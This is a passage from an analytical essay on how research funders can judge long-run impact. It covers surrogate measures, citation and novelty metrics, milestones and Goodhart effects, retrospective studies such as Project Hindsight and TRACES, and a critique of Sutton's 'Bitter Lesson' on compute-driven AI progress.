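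After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7 percent), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a matching placebo (3.0 percent). *Preliminary report* (1989) put the risk of death on the drugs at 2.5 times the risk on placebo, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

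All of these patients had responded to treatment in the first phase, so the drugs would have looked successful in a study that measured only heartbeats. The early beats did predict death, but the drugs must also have affected the patients in some other way that the investigators couldn't identify.

Drug regulators still rely on proxies, partly because patients may die while waiting for better evidence. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* cites a review of cancer drugs that the United States approved between 2008 and 2012. Regulators had based 67 percent of the approvals on a proxy. After 4.5 years on the market, 86 percent of those drugs had either failed to show longer survival or had unknown effects on it. Some of the drugs with unknown effects may have lengthened patients' lives, but doctors couldn't tell patients whether they would.

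### Combining several early measures

Using several early measures can capture more of the ways in which a treatment affects the final result. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, developed a method that combines them into one prediction. It needs two sets of data. The old data contain early measures and long-run results, but needn't record who received the treatment. The new data come from an experiment whose long-run results haven't arrived yet. The economists use the old data to predict a long-run result for each person in the experiment, and then compare the average predictions:

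estimated effect = average of μ(S, X) among treated people − average of μ(S, X) among untreated people

The surrogate index, μ(S, X), is the average long-run result in the old data for people with early measures S and characteristics X that the researchers knew beforehand. Suppose that in the old data each extra point on a maths test goes with $100 a year in later earnings, and each extra point on a reading test with $50. If smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, the estimated effect on earnings is 4 × $100 + 2 × $50, or $500 a year.

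The method rests on three assumptions. The treated and untreated groups must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. The early measures must together meet Prentice's criterion. And the early measures must predict the long-run result in the same way in both sets of data. A World Bank blog illustrates the last assumption with the example of a job-training experiment in Guatemala whose analysts predict long-term employment from Mexican records.

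Athey and colleagues tried the method on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s. In Riverside, the programme randomly assigned 4,405 welfare recipients to training and job-search help and 1,040 to a control group. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The economists set that result aside and tried to predict it from the first 18 months of employment, earnings and welfare records, using old data on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego.

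The index predicted that the programme would raise employment by 6.1 points. Averaging the programme's effect over the first year and a half would have given 11.7 points, because the early gains later faded. The index allowed for that fading because the old data showed how well having a job early on predicts later employment. For earnings, the prediction was $239 a quarter and the true figure was $249.

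A close match doesn't mean all the assumptions held. At a year and a half, the economists found no sign that the programme affected employment except through the early measures. But people in Riverside had significantly different long-run results from people elsewhere with the same early records, so the third assumption failed. The resulting error happened to be small. Without that assumption, the data were compatible with any effect from −7.6 to 19.4 points. Without Prentice's criterion, they were compatible with any effect from −18.6 to 12.4 points.

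The economists could run these checks only because they had the nine-year results. An analyst in 1990 would not have known that one quarter of data gives a badly wrong answer (1.1 points) and that six quarters give a good one. The test was also fairly easy because those six quarters make up a sixth of the nine-year average. Athey and colleagues hope researchers will build a library of early measures that have matched long-run results in several studies.

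Technology companies can build such a library quickly because they run many experiments. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) checked the method on 200 tests at Netflix, treating the effect after two months as the final result. A research funder would have to wait decades to make that many checks. Of the changes the index would have led Netflix to adopt, 79 percent were also clear successes after two months, and the index identified 65 percent of all the clear successes.

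### A grant that only makes papers appear sooner

Suppose a research team will publish its paper one year after the funding decision if it gets a grant, because it can hire help, and two years after if it doesn't. Either way, the paper earns 10 citations a year for 15 years, and the discovery is worth the same in the long run. Three years after the decision, the paper has 20 citations if the project was funded and 10 if it wasn't. The grant seems to have doubled the project's impact, although it added nothing to the discovery's long-run value.

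An unfunded project with 20 citations after three years must have a better paper, one that earns 20 a year and will reach 300. A funded project with 20 citations will reach only 150. The three-year count therefore fails Prentice's criterion, because projects with the same count have different long-run results depending on whether they had a grant. An index based on old, unfunded projects would multiply three-year citations by 15 and attribute 150 extra citations to the grant. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which covers practice at technology companies, uses the term "autosurrogate" for this kind of shortcut, in which a short-run effect on a measure, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, stands in for the long-run effect.

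Counting each paper's citations from its own publication date corrects this error, but it would not help if the grant paid for conference travel that made the same paper better known. Conversely, a grant that lets a scientist take on a harder problem may delay the next paper and lower the three-year count, even if the work is worth far more.

Hidden differences between researchers can also make early citations misleading. Suppose well-known laboratories earn more early citations because everyone reads their papers, and also make more discoveries because they attract the best students. Early citations will then predict discoveries in past data. If a grant pays for publicity, citations will rise and discoveries won't, but an index based on early citations will predict more discoveries. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024)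 shows that this kind of confounding can make an index overestimate long-run effects. In an extreme case, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox, a change to a website could increase short-term use but drive users away in the long run.

### Slow recognition of novel papers

Citations can also mislead a funder who is choosing between kinds of research. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, compared novel papers with others among 1,056,936 articles from 2001. They measured novelty by looking for pairs of journals in a paper's references that no paper since 1980 had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs with little in common. For example, one 2001 paper explained how valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, acts on cells. It cited 42 journals, and nine of the 861 possible pairs were new. The paper prompted many studies of the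 drug as a cancer treatment.

Highly novel papers were more likely than others to end up among the most-cited 1 percent, and their citation counts varied more. But according to an article on VoxEU, they were less likely to be top cited when the count covered fewer than five years, and significantly more likely only when it covered at least nine. As in the heart trial, the early measure gives the opposite of the long-run result, so a funder that checked after three years would conclude that novel work produced fewer top-cited papers.

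Novel papers were significantly more likely to be highly cited outside their own field but not within it, so specialists who looked only at their own literature could miss the value of these papers. The comparison may overstate how well novel work does, because a new pair of journals counted only if at least one other paper reused it within three years. This rule removes trivial combinations but also some ideas that nobody followed up. Wang and colleagues tested other versions of the measure, and they note that researchers who define novelty differently have reached conflicting conclusions about whether it raises or lowers average citations.

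Some papers wait much longer. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, searched 22 million papers for ones that people ignored for years and then cited heavily. For each paper they drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its best year, and measured how far the paper fell below the line on the way:

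B = sum of (ℓₜ − cₜ) ÷ max(1, cₜ), from publication to the best year

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year *t* and ℓₜ is the height of the line in that year. A paper whose yearly citations rise steadily from 0 to 10 over ten years scores zero. A paper with no citations until it gets 10 in its tenth year scores 45, enough to put it in the top 1 percent.

A 1958 paper on a method for making graphite oxide has the second-highest score. Its citations took off in 2007, after interest in graphene had grown. Citations of Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on a statistical technique now called principal component analysis didn't take off until 2002. Ke and colleagues found that scores vary continuously, with no clear gap between such papers and ordinary ones. About 80 percent of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers got at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines.

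A paper can gain citations late even if its early readers judged it correctly. Few chemists needed graphite oxide in 1960, and its later value depended on discoveries that nobody had made yet. Early citations are also a reasonable guide for most papers, whose yearly citations peak early and then fall. They are least reliable for the rare papers that become important late, and if hits account for most of the value of research, missing those papers is a serious error.

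### Citations compared with expert ratings and prizes

Funders can't measure the value of research directly, so studies of citations have to compare them with something else, such as expert judgment. *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022) reviews comparisons of citations with the ratings that British panels give university departments. In archaeology, the correlation between a department's rating and its staff's average citations was 0.85. In most biomedical fields it was between about 0.57 and 0.82, but in nursing there was no significant correlation.

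Citations match panel ratings less closely for individuals than for departments. Among music departments the correlation was about 0.8, but it fell to 0.46 when researchers used individuals' citation counts. Averaging over many people cancels much of the luck in each person's count. *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (2022) looked at single articles in Britain's 2021 assessment and found no field in which all of the 25 most-cited articles received the top rating, though seven fields came close. Citations could therefore help a funder compare large groups of grants in the same field, but they are much less reliable for a single project. Even the agreement on departments may overstate the value of citations, because panel members probably knew which papers were famous.

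Citation counts can also be compared with prizes. *Measuring the Potential of Scientific Literature* (2025) identified 712 papers behind Nobel Prizes and found that their average citation count was far above normal. However, prizes themselves attract citations. *The Boundary-Spanning Mechanisms of Nobel Prize Winning Papers* (2021) also describes earlier work on the medicine prize in which a higher citation rank did not always go with a better chance of winning.

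*Going beneath the shoulders of giants* (2019) compared 74 Nobel papers with others that were published in the same year and had a similar number of citations after ten years. Eventually, 50 of the 74 had more citations than their matched papers, and 65 scored higher on a measure of influence that also accounts for how knowledge spreads through later papers. If citations after ten years had reflected every difference that mattered, only about half of the Nobel papers should have scored higher. Some of the later gap may be due to the prizes.

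The disruption index, another measure based on citations, scores a paper highly if later papers cite it without also citing the older work it built on. An earlier study had put the average Nobel paper in the top 2 percent on this index. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) put the average only in about the top 7 percent when it counted five years of citations, and found that most Nobel papers had negative scores. A few extremely disruptive papers had pulled up the average. A low disruption score therefore doesn't mean that research was unimportant, which is a reason for caution about Azoulay and Greenblatt's finding that NIH renewed fewer grants for disruptive work.

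Recent studies also suggest that some new contributions earn more citations than others. In *Triadic Novelty* (2025), papers that introduced new topics were not cited significantly more or less than others over five years. They tended to earn more citations only if other researchers took up the topic. *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (2026) used a language model to sort 15,322 *Nature Communications* articles by whether their theory, methods or results were new. Articles in which only the results were new earned more citations than articles that were new in all three ways, and were more likely to be among the most cited 1 percent.

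The second study raises the concern that citations undervalue more ambitious articles. That may be true, but articles that try to do everything at once may also be less useful to other scientists. A funder can't settle this from citations alone, and has no equivalent of CAST's death count to check them against.

### What milestones reveal about a project

A milestone is a result that a team promises to achieve by a certain date, such as a battery that stores a given amount of energy per kilogram within 18 months. Milestones come much sooner than citations, and it is usually clear whether the team met them. DARPA and ARPA-E use milestones to manage their projects.

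Reaching a milestone is good evidence that a project can succeed. Suppose a new battery depends on three steps, each with an independent 50 percent chance of working. The chance that all three work is 12.5 percent at the start and rises to 25 percent once the first step is complete. A funder can use that information long before the battery reaches the market, and can stop paying if the first step clearly fails.

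Milestones don't measure how much a project would be worth if it succeeded. Suppose a safe project has a 90 percent chance of producing $10 million in benefits, and a risky one of the same cost has a 10 percent chance of producing $200 million. Their expected values are $9 million and $20 million. If the risky project misses a milestone and its chance of success falls to 5 percent, its expected value is still $10 million. A funder that ranked projects by milestones would cut it and keep the safe project, which is meeting every target but has a lower expected value.

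Milestones also cover only what people can foresee. The biologists who described *Thermus aquaticus* in 1969 could have set and met a target for the number of hot springs they surveyed, but nobody then could have written a milestone for a method of copying DNA that didn't exist yet. Milestones therefore suit the later stages of engineering better than open-ended research, where the most valuable result may not be in the plan.

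Because milestones have dates, a funder can also use them to test how well its staff forecast. If a programme manager writes down the chance of meeting each one, colleagues will soon have dozens of forecasts to score. The scores measure skill at predicting progress, which may be quite different from skill at choosing projects worth finishing. They are meaningful only if the funder keeps each milestone's original wording. ARPA-E's directors often revise milestones, which may be good management, but meeting a revised milestone doesn't count as meeting the original.

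### How measures degrade when people are rewarded for them

A measure that worked well in old data can stop working once money or promotion depends on it, a problem often called Goodhart's law. Athey and colleagues give the example of online advertisements. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them were probably interested in the product, so clicks predicted sales. But an advertiser who is paid by the click can write a misleading headline that attracts people who will never buy anything, and clicks then no longer predict sales.

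Scientists whose funding depends on how many papers they publish can divide one study into three. Those who need citations within three years can choose crowded topics, where many people will soon cite them, and avoid novel combinations of ideas that take nine years to attract many citations. Scientists can do this without being dishonest, and a funder might also shift research toward fast-moving topics through selection alone, if it keeps renewing people who already prefer them.

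Milestones are particularly easy to game because the team usually helps write them. Suppose teams meet 60 percent of their milestones in a programme's first year. The funder then announces that renewals will depend on this rate, and three years later it is 90 percent. The teams may have become better at research, or they may have learned to promise less. The funder can't tell which from the rate alone, and if the teams are promising less, the programme may be achieving less than before.

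Using several measures makes gaming harder. Athey and colleagues suggest measuring the time people spend on the seller's website as well as clicks, since a misleading headline is less likely to keep people there. They make the same argument about schools, where teachers who prepare pupils for one test can raise its scores without improving long-run results. But if a funder rewards every measure, researchers will have a reason to target all of them.

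A funder could have outside experts read a random sample of its funded work each year, without seeing citations or milestone ratings, and judge how useful the work was. If citations rose for several years while the experts' ratings stayed flat, the funder would have reason to suspect that researchers were aiming for citations. The experts' ratings could also be wrong, but researchers would have less reason to chase them if the ratings didn't affect grants.

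## Tracing breakthroughs back to the research behind them

An investigator can start with a successful innovation, such as a missile or a heart operation, and work backwards instead of waiting to see what a grant leads to. The investigator lists the earlier findings the innovation depended on and classifies each by who did the work and why. If most of the findings came from one kind of research, that looks like a reason to fund more of it. Two American government agencies tried this method in the 1960s and reached opposite conclusions.

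### Project Hindsight

The US Defense Department wanted to know what it had gained from the roughly $10 billion it spent on science and technology between 1946 and 1963. For the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 weapons systems and other military equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a torpedo and a transport aircraft. They looked for science or technology that each system's predecessor had lacked, and traced it back to "events", each of which was a new idea together with the work that first tested it. The teams documented 710 events, which they thought was between a third and a half of what a fuller search would have found.

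Sherwin and Isenson reported in *Project Hindsight* (1967) that a new weapon outperformed its predecessor mainly because it combined many innovations, only about 10 percent of which had existed when engineers designed the older weapon. They classified 91 percent of the research events they traced as technology and 9 percent as science. Undirected science, meaning research not aimed at a practical problem, accounted for 0.3 percent of the events, or about two. Nearly 95 percent of the events had begun with a recognised military need.

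The method gave fairly consistent results. Two teams studied the same torpedo separately, and the larger set of events included about 90 percent of the smaller set. The two sets also had much the same mix of funders, costs and types of laboratory. But both teams used the same definitions and may have shared blind spots. The Minuteman II team noted that companies were happy to supply reports of their contributions, while government laboratories had often changed staff and had less reason to search their files. The counts therefore partly reflect who kept good records and wanted credit.

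The teams also gave every event equal weight. Kreilkamp, a philosopher at the National Science Foundation, objected that this counted the transistor the same as minor improvements. Hindsight's final report defends equal weights only within a single weapons system, where each of 100 or 200 advances made a small difference.

### TRACES

Many scientists saw Hindsight as an attack on basic research. Comroe and Dripps (1974) wrote that it had strengthened the Johnson administration's position on basic research. Federal officials, though, doubted that it had any direct bearing on the usefulness of basic research in general, according to Physics Today's *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study*.

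The National Science Foundation, which mainly funds basic research, commissioned its own study from a research institute in Chicago. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) traced five civilian innovations: magnetic ferrites (materials used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique for trapping and studying reactive molecules). The investigators sorted the key events into "mission-oriented" research, development, and "nonmission" research, which scientists did to understand something without special regard for its use.

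About 70 percent of the events were nonmission research. These were most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation, and some dated from the 1850s. The history of ferrites, for example, starts with work on crystal chemistry in 1895, continues through magnetic theory, ceramics and telecommunications, and ends with their first commercial use in computers in the early 1950s.

### Why the two studies disagreed

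Hindsight's teams counted only work done after the Second World War, so for most systems they looked back about 20 years. Within that window, directed basic research took a median of nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. Much of the undirected research that mattered would therefore have been too old to count. The teams also left out science that the old and new weapons shared. Hindsight's final report acknowledges that if they had counted each use of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations or Ohm's law, those uses would have far outnumbered the recent events. It warns readers not to draw conclusions about the long-term value of undirected research.

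The TRACES figures can be used to estimate roughly how much the window matters. About 30 percent of the nonmission events and 62 percent of the mission-oriented ones happened in the 20 years before the innovation. Of every 100 events, 70 were nonmission, and a 20-year window would keep 21 of those. It would keep 19 to 30 of the other 30, depending on how many were development work, which tends to come late. The nonmission share would fall from 70 percent to between 41 and 53 percent. That is a large drop, but the share would still be far above 0.3 percent, so the window can't explain the whole disagreement.

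Definitions explain some of the remaining difference. Hindsight counted research as undirected only if it was not clearly part of a larger programme coordinated by an agency with a practical mission. TRACES classified research by what the scientist was trying to learn. Suppose a physicist studies crystals out of curiosity, on a salary from a Navy programme to improve radar. Hindsight's teams could have called this directed research, while the TRACES investigators could have called it nonmission. Hindsight's teams also classed much work on new materials as technology, and TRACES might have counted some of that work as nonmission research.

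The two studies also examined different kinds of success. Most of the weapons in Hindsight improved on something that already worked, and many of the events took place while engineers were developing the new version (about 60 percent of them for Minuteman II). TRACES looked at new kinds of product and stopped at their introduction, so it left out the engineering that later improved them. The first video recorder may well have owed more to basic science than the second Minuteman did, so a funder could accept both findings and still not know how to divide its budget.

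Zachary Pirtle and Jared Moore, writing in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), defend Hindsight's shorter window for mature technology. They point out that its events became rarer towards the early end of the window, whereas one would expect the opposite if a lot of important work lay just beyond 20 years. The argument is reasonable, but older events may also look rarer because people forget them or take them for granted, and the rule against counting shared science excluded many of the oldest ones.

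Each agency got an answer that suited it. The Defense Department found that 95 percent of the events had defence funding, and the National Science Foundation found that basic research came first. Neither agency was necessarily dishonest, since investigators with different aims will choose different cases and definitions. But an agency that chooses both can largely determine the result.

### Comroe and Dripps on heart and lung medicine

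Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, two medical researchers, wanted better evidence on what leads to new treatments. In 1976 they published a study of ten major advances in heart and lung medicine. They and their advisers identified 529 key articles. According to *From Bedside to Bench* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2003), 62 percent of these reported basic research, and 41 percent were not clinically oriented at the time.

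The two percentages differ because Comroe and Dripps counted research as basic if it tried to find the mechanism behind an effect, even if the scientist was studying patients. If 62 percent of the articles were basic and 59 percent were clinically oriented, at least 21 percent were both. So at most 41 percent were basic in the narrower sense of having no medical aim.

Advocates of basic research often cited Comroe and Dripps's study. In Britain, the research councils' spending on basic research rose from £444 million (42 percent of civil research and development) in 1991/92 to £769 million (61 percent) in 1998/99. Grant and colleagues don't claim that the study caused this increase, but they thought a study with so much influence needed checking. Richard Smith had already called it unscientific in 1987 and asked for bigger and better studies.

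Grant and colleagues tried to repeat Comroe and Dripps's study for the intensive care of newborn babies. They concluded that the method, as reported, was not repeatable, reliable or valid. In their own version, experts they surveyed picked five of the most important advances, and the team used publication and citation databases to find the research behind them. Looking back about 17 years, they could describe only 2 to 21 percent of that research as basic.

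This result undermines the 62 percent as a general figure, but it doesn't establish a better one. Newborn care may depend less on basic research than heart surgery does, and the 17-year window is even shorter than Hindsight's. Different definitions of basic research may also matter. Citation studies at the time commonly classified a paper by its journal, on a four-level scale from clinical observation to basic research. On that scale, a paper about the mechanism of a disease counts as clinical if it appears in a clinical journal, whereas Comroe and Dripps would have called it basic. Grant and colleagues warned against reading too much into their numbers.

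### What successes can't reveal

Even if everyone agreed on the window and the definitions, a funder could not learn from a study of successes alone which kind of research succeeds more often. Suppose an agency funds 900 targeted projects and 100 exploratory ones, and 45 of the targeted projects and 10 of the exploratory ones later contribute to something important. An investigator who traces those successes will credit 82 percent of them to targeted research. But exploratory projects succeeded 10 percent of the time and targeted ones only 5 percent, so the agency may be better off funding more exploratory work. The investigator can't calculate those rates without also counting the 945 projects that didn't contribute to anything important.

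Hindsight's teams did compare some of their counts with spending. The shares of events from universities, companies and military laboratories were within a few percentage points of their shares of research funds, so none seemed more productive than the others. The comparison between funders is less convincing. Industry and other federal agencies spent about $6 billion on research while the Defense Department spent $10 billion, so according to the final report, they might have been expected to produce about 40 percent of the events. They produced about 5 percent, but most of that $6 billion wasn't meant to improve weapons, and its benefits would have appeared in products that Hindsight didn't examine.

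The same problem affects the lessons investigators draw from individual stories. Hindsight's teams found several important contributions by scientists whose peers had thought their approach was wrong. Each had to break away and find new money, and the final report cited this as an argument for keeping many separate sources of funding. That may be good policy, but the teams had not looked for scientists who did the same and turned out to be wrong, and there may have been many more of them.

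Hindsight's final report admits that the project had no control group and did not investigate failures, partly because failure is hard to define. The Navaho missile, for example, never entered service, but its engineers developed guidance systems and rocket engines that later missiles used. Despite this difficulty, a funder could record what became of every project it started without deciding in advance which ones to call failures.

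Records of failure are also harder to find. When NCSES, the US government's statistical agency for science and engineering, studied products that had failed after reaching the market, it had to rely mainly on press reports. It sorted the products by the main cause of failure. But a cause that is common among failures may be just as common among successes, so studying only failures has the same weakness as studying only successes. Such a study would also miss ideas that failed in the laboratory.

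A trace also doesn't show what would have happened without the research. An innovation may have drawn on an early finding that somebody else would have made six months later, or that engineers could have replaced with another method. Hindsight's teams sometimes doubted that a group was the original inventor, but accepted its claim if the group honestly believed it. If another group had already made the same invention, the weapon might well have included it without the credited group's work.

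### Project Retrosight

Project Retrosight, led by RAND Europe, started from grants instead of successes. Its researchers took a stratified random sample of heart and stroke research projects from major funders in Australia, Canada and Britain, and wrote case studies of what 29 of the projects had led to over 15 to 20 years. They scored each project on its contribution to knowledge, to training and later research, to policy and products, to health, and to the wider economy.

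Basic research had more academic influence, and clinical research did more for policy, practice and health. How much a project added to academic knowledge did not correlate with its wider benefits, which is another reason to be cautious about judging medical research by its papers. Most of the economic benefits came from a small number of projects.

The researchers chose projects without requiring a success, so their sample could include projects that had achieved little. This corrects the main bias in Hindsight, TRACES and the study by Comroe and Dripps. But 29 grants is a very small sample when hits are rare. If one project in 100 is a hit, there is about a 75 percent chance that a sample of 29 contains none. The follow-up period also favours clinical research, since basic research often takes longer than 20 years to affect treatment.

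Starting from grants does not show what would have happened without them, because all 29 projects had received money and the researchers had no matching group of rejected proposals.

### Tracing through patents and drug approvals

Databases now let researchers trace many more cases, but it still matters whether they work backwards from successes or forwards from the research. *Contribution of NIH Funding to New Drug Approvals 2010–2016* (Galkina Cleary et al., 2018) worked backwards from 210 new drugs and found that NIH had funded published research related to every one of them. More than 90 percent of that funding was for research on the drugs' biological targets, not on the drugs themselves. The study looked only at approved drugs. Companies also test many drugs that fail, and NIH has probably funded research on most of their targets too. If so, knowing that NIH funded research on a target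 doesn't help a funder judge whether that target is more likely than another to lead to a successful drug.

In *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research*, Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017) traced more than 365,000 NIH grants, awarded over 27 years, forward to patents. About 10 percent led directly to a patent, and about 30 percent produced a paper that a patent later cited. Basic and applied grants were about equally likely to produce such a paper. This comparison is more useful than the one between Hindsight and TRACES because it uses a common definition and includes grants that produced no patents. It does not show whether companies would have made the inventions without the research their patents cited.

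To estimate that, researchers have to combine tracing with the kind of comparison economists make around funding cut-offs. NIH's units have separate budgets, so a proposal on one disease can win funding while an equally good one on another disease doesn't. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (2019), Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and Sampat used this to find research areas that had received more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. They then traced the research to patents held by companies. An extra $10 million in an area led to about 2.7 additional patents. The estimate applies to funding for a whole area, so it can't identify which grants made the difference, and it counts a patent on a major drug the same as one nobody uses.

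## The bitter lesson as a verdict on AI research strategies

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is a well-known attempt to learn from past successes in AI. Richard Sutton won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. He looked back over 70 years of AI and concluded that general methods that exploit computation had proved the most effective "by a large margin". They beat methods into which researchers had built human knowledge of a problem, such as the principles good chess players follow.

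Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, while most researchers work as though the amount available to them were fixed. If it were, adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it pull ahead. Researchers could pursue both approaches, but Sutton argues that in practice time spent on one is taken from the other, people become attached to their approach, and built-in knowledge complicates a system in ways that make it harder to scale up.

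### Chess, Go, speech and vision

Sutton names two general methods that seem to improve indefinitely with more computation. One is search, in which a computer examines huge numbers of possibilities, and the other is learning, in which it adjusts itself using data or experience.

The program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 used massive search. This dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The case is evidence for search but not for learning, which played little part in the program. The program also ran on special hardware, so its designers had done more than wait for ordinary computers to improve.

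The same change happened in Go about 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into using human knowledge to avoid search, but programs that combined search with learning from self-play overtook theirs. A more direct comparison is between Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which learned partly from human games, and its successor AlphaZero, which learned only by playing itself. Patel noted in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Sutton, that AlphaZero would beat AlphaGo every time, although AlphaZero also had a different design.

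In speech recognition, some entrants to a DARPA competition in the 1970s built knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract into their systems. Others used hidden Markov models, a statistical method for estimating what a speaker most probably said. The statistical systems needed much more computation, and they won. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on huge amounts of data, later did better still with even less human knowledge.

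Early vision programs looked for edges, simple solid shapes or hand-designed image features. Deep learning replaced these programs too. But Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks keep some built-in assumptions, including convolution, which applies the same pattern detector at every position in an image. Vision researchers thus replaced detailed human knowledge with a few broad assumptions, which are still a form of human knowledge.

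### A description, a forecast and advice

People use the bitter lesson as a description that general methods have won in the past, as a forecast that they will keep winning, and as advice that researchers should work on them now. Sutton is cautious about the forecast. He told Patel that the lesson is an observation about one 70-year period and needn't apply to the next 70 years. In the essay, he is much firmer about the advice, and tells researchers to build systems that can make discoveries instead of systems that contain what people have already discovered.

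The bitter lesson's description of AI progress could be true and its advice still wrong for many researchers. Suppose computing power doubles every two years, and expert knowledge improves a system as much as multiplying its computation by 20 would. A general method will catch up in just under nine years. A team with a three-year grant should use the expert knowledge, while a funder that plans to support the field for 15 years should back the general method.

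### Whether the losing methods were bad bets

Sutton introduces his cases as prominent examples of researchers learning the lesson too late, so he chose them because they fit. Like Hindsight and TRACES, the essay is weakened by sampling only successes. It leaves out general methods that used plenty of computation and failed, and problems on which expert knowledge stayed ahead. Chess and Go are also unusually favourable to general methods, because a computer can be given the exact rules and can easily play itself millions of times.

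The essay doesn't show that the researchers whose approaches lost had chosen badly, given what they knew. Sutton himself says that building in knowledge always helps in the short term. Researchers could have expected faster computers, since Gordon Moore had published his prediction about computer chips in 1965. But they also needed to know which general method would benefit, and hindsight bias makes that look easier than it was. Anyone who bet on neural networks in 1985 would have waited more than 20 years for convincing results.

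*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that this delay had more to do with machines than with ideas. Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Researchers had invented most of the components of deep learning by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors handled the calculations badly. They work through instructions largely one at a time, while a neural network needs a vast number of simple multiplications at once. In the 2000s, researchers found that graphics chips, developed for video games and films, did this well. In 2012, a Google project used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

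So neural networks needed a particular kind of computation, which was cheap partly because of the market for video games. Without that market, neural networks might have looked like a failure for another decade. Hooker concedes that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her best evidence is a newer design called capsule networks, which runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the chips that now dominate AI. A new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so nobody is likely to build one just to give an unproven idea a fair test. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about Transformers, the design behind today's language models, because chipmakers now optimise for them.

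Hooker's history also partly supports Sutton. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers mostly programmed in LISP and Prolog, languages that suited systems built from logical rules and made neural networks awkward to write. Several of the specialised machines of the 1980s also favoured logic programming. Knowledge-based AI therefore had better-suited tools for decades and still lost. Hardware probably influenced which general method won, and when, more than whether general methods beat built-in knowledge.

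### Brooks's reply

A week after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied with *A Better Lesson*, which argues that the winning systems still rely on human ingenuity. People design the network and choose how to train it. They designed convolution, for example, so that a network wouldn't have to learn separately that a cat can appear anywhere in a picture. They also collect and label the training data, which Brooks considers just as much a way of building in knowledge as writing rules. He wants researchers to compare the total human work, money and energy each approach requires, and points out that a self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, while a human brain needs 20.

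Sutton's position allows for some of this. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that AI does need "fancy algorithms", as long as they improve with more computation. Convolution meets that condition. A commenter on Brooks's post suggested a similar compromise, in which designers build in knowledge that rules out wrong answers without ruling out right ones.

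This defence makes the lesson nearly circular. If a human-designed network counts as a general method whenever it scales well, the lesson amounts to little more than the claim that methods that scale well benefit from scale. It is informative only if we can tell in advance which designs are general. Sutton's advice to avoid building in our ideas about space, objects or symmetries is a start, but convolution itself builds in ideas about space and symmetry.

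Brooks also warned that Moore's law was slowing, which would remove the reason general methods win. Computing capacity for AI kept growing anyway, by 2.6 times in a year according to a November 2026 analysis reported in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Much of this growth comes from spending. Moore's law alone would give about 1.4 times a year, and Anthropic's spending on computation is increasing about fourfold a year. Sutton's explanation, however, was that computation gets cheaper for everybody, including a university department with a fixed budget. Brooks was right that the largest systems would become too expensive for universities.

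### Dividing progress between computation and algorithms

Researchers have tried to measure how much of AI's recent progress came from computation. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied how 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 scored on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They modeled each score as a function of the model's training computation, release date and developer. They estimated that ten times as much computation would raise a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent.

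Among the best models, computation accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance because companies bought so much of it. Computation for the top model rose almost 5,000-fold over the period, while improvements that all developers shared made training about 7.5 times as efficient. These gains multiply, so they should be compared by their logarithms, 3.7 and 0.9. If companies had increased computation only 7.5-fold, the two would have contributed equally.

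For smaller models, methods mattered much more. Major developers cut the computation needed to reach a modest fixed score by a factor of 50. Even within one company, some models used computation about 40 times as efficiently as others.

The period's end date also favors the case for computation. The best model in the data was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, its successor GPT-5 used less training computation. OpenAI had put more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model. Epoch also found that on some tests, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were as big an improvement as the Transformer. That was an advance in method, although these models also use much more computation when they answer.

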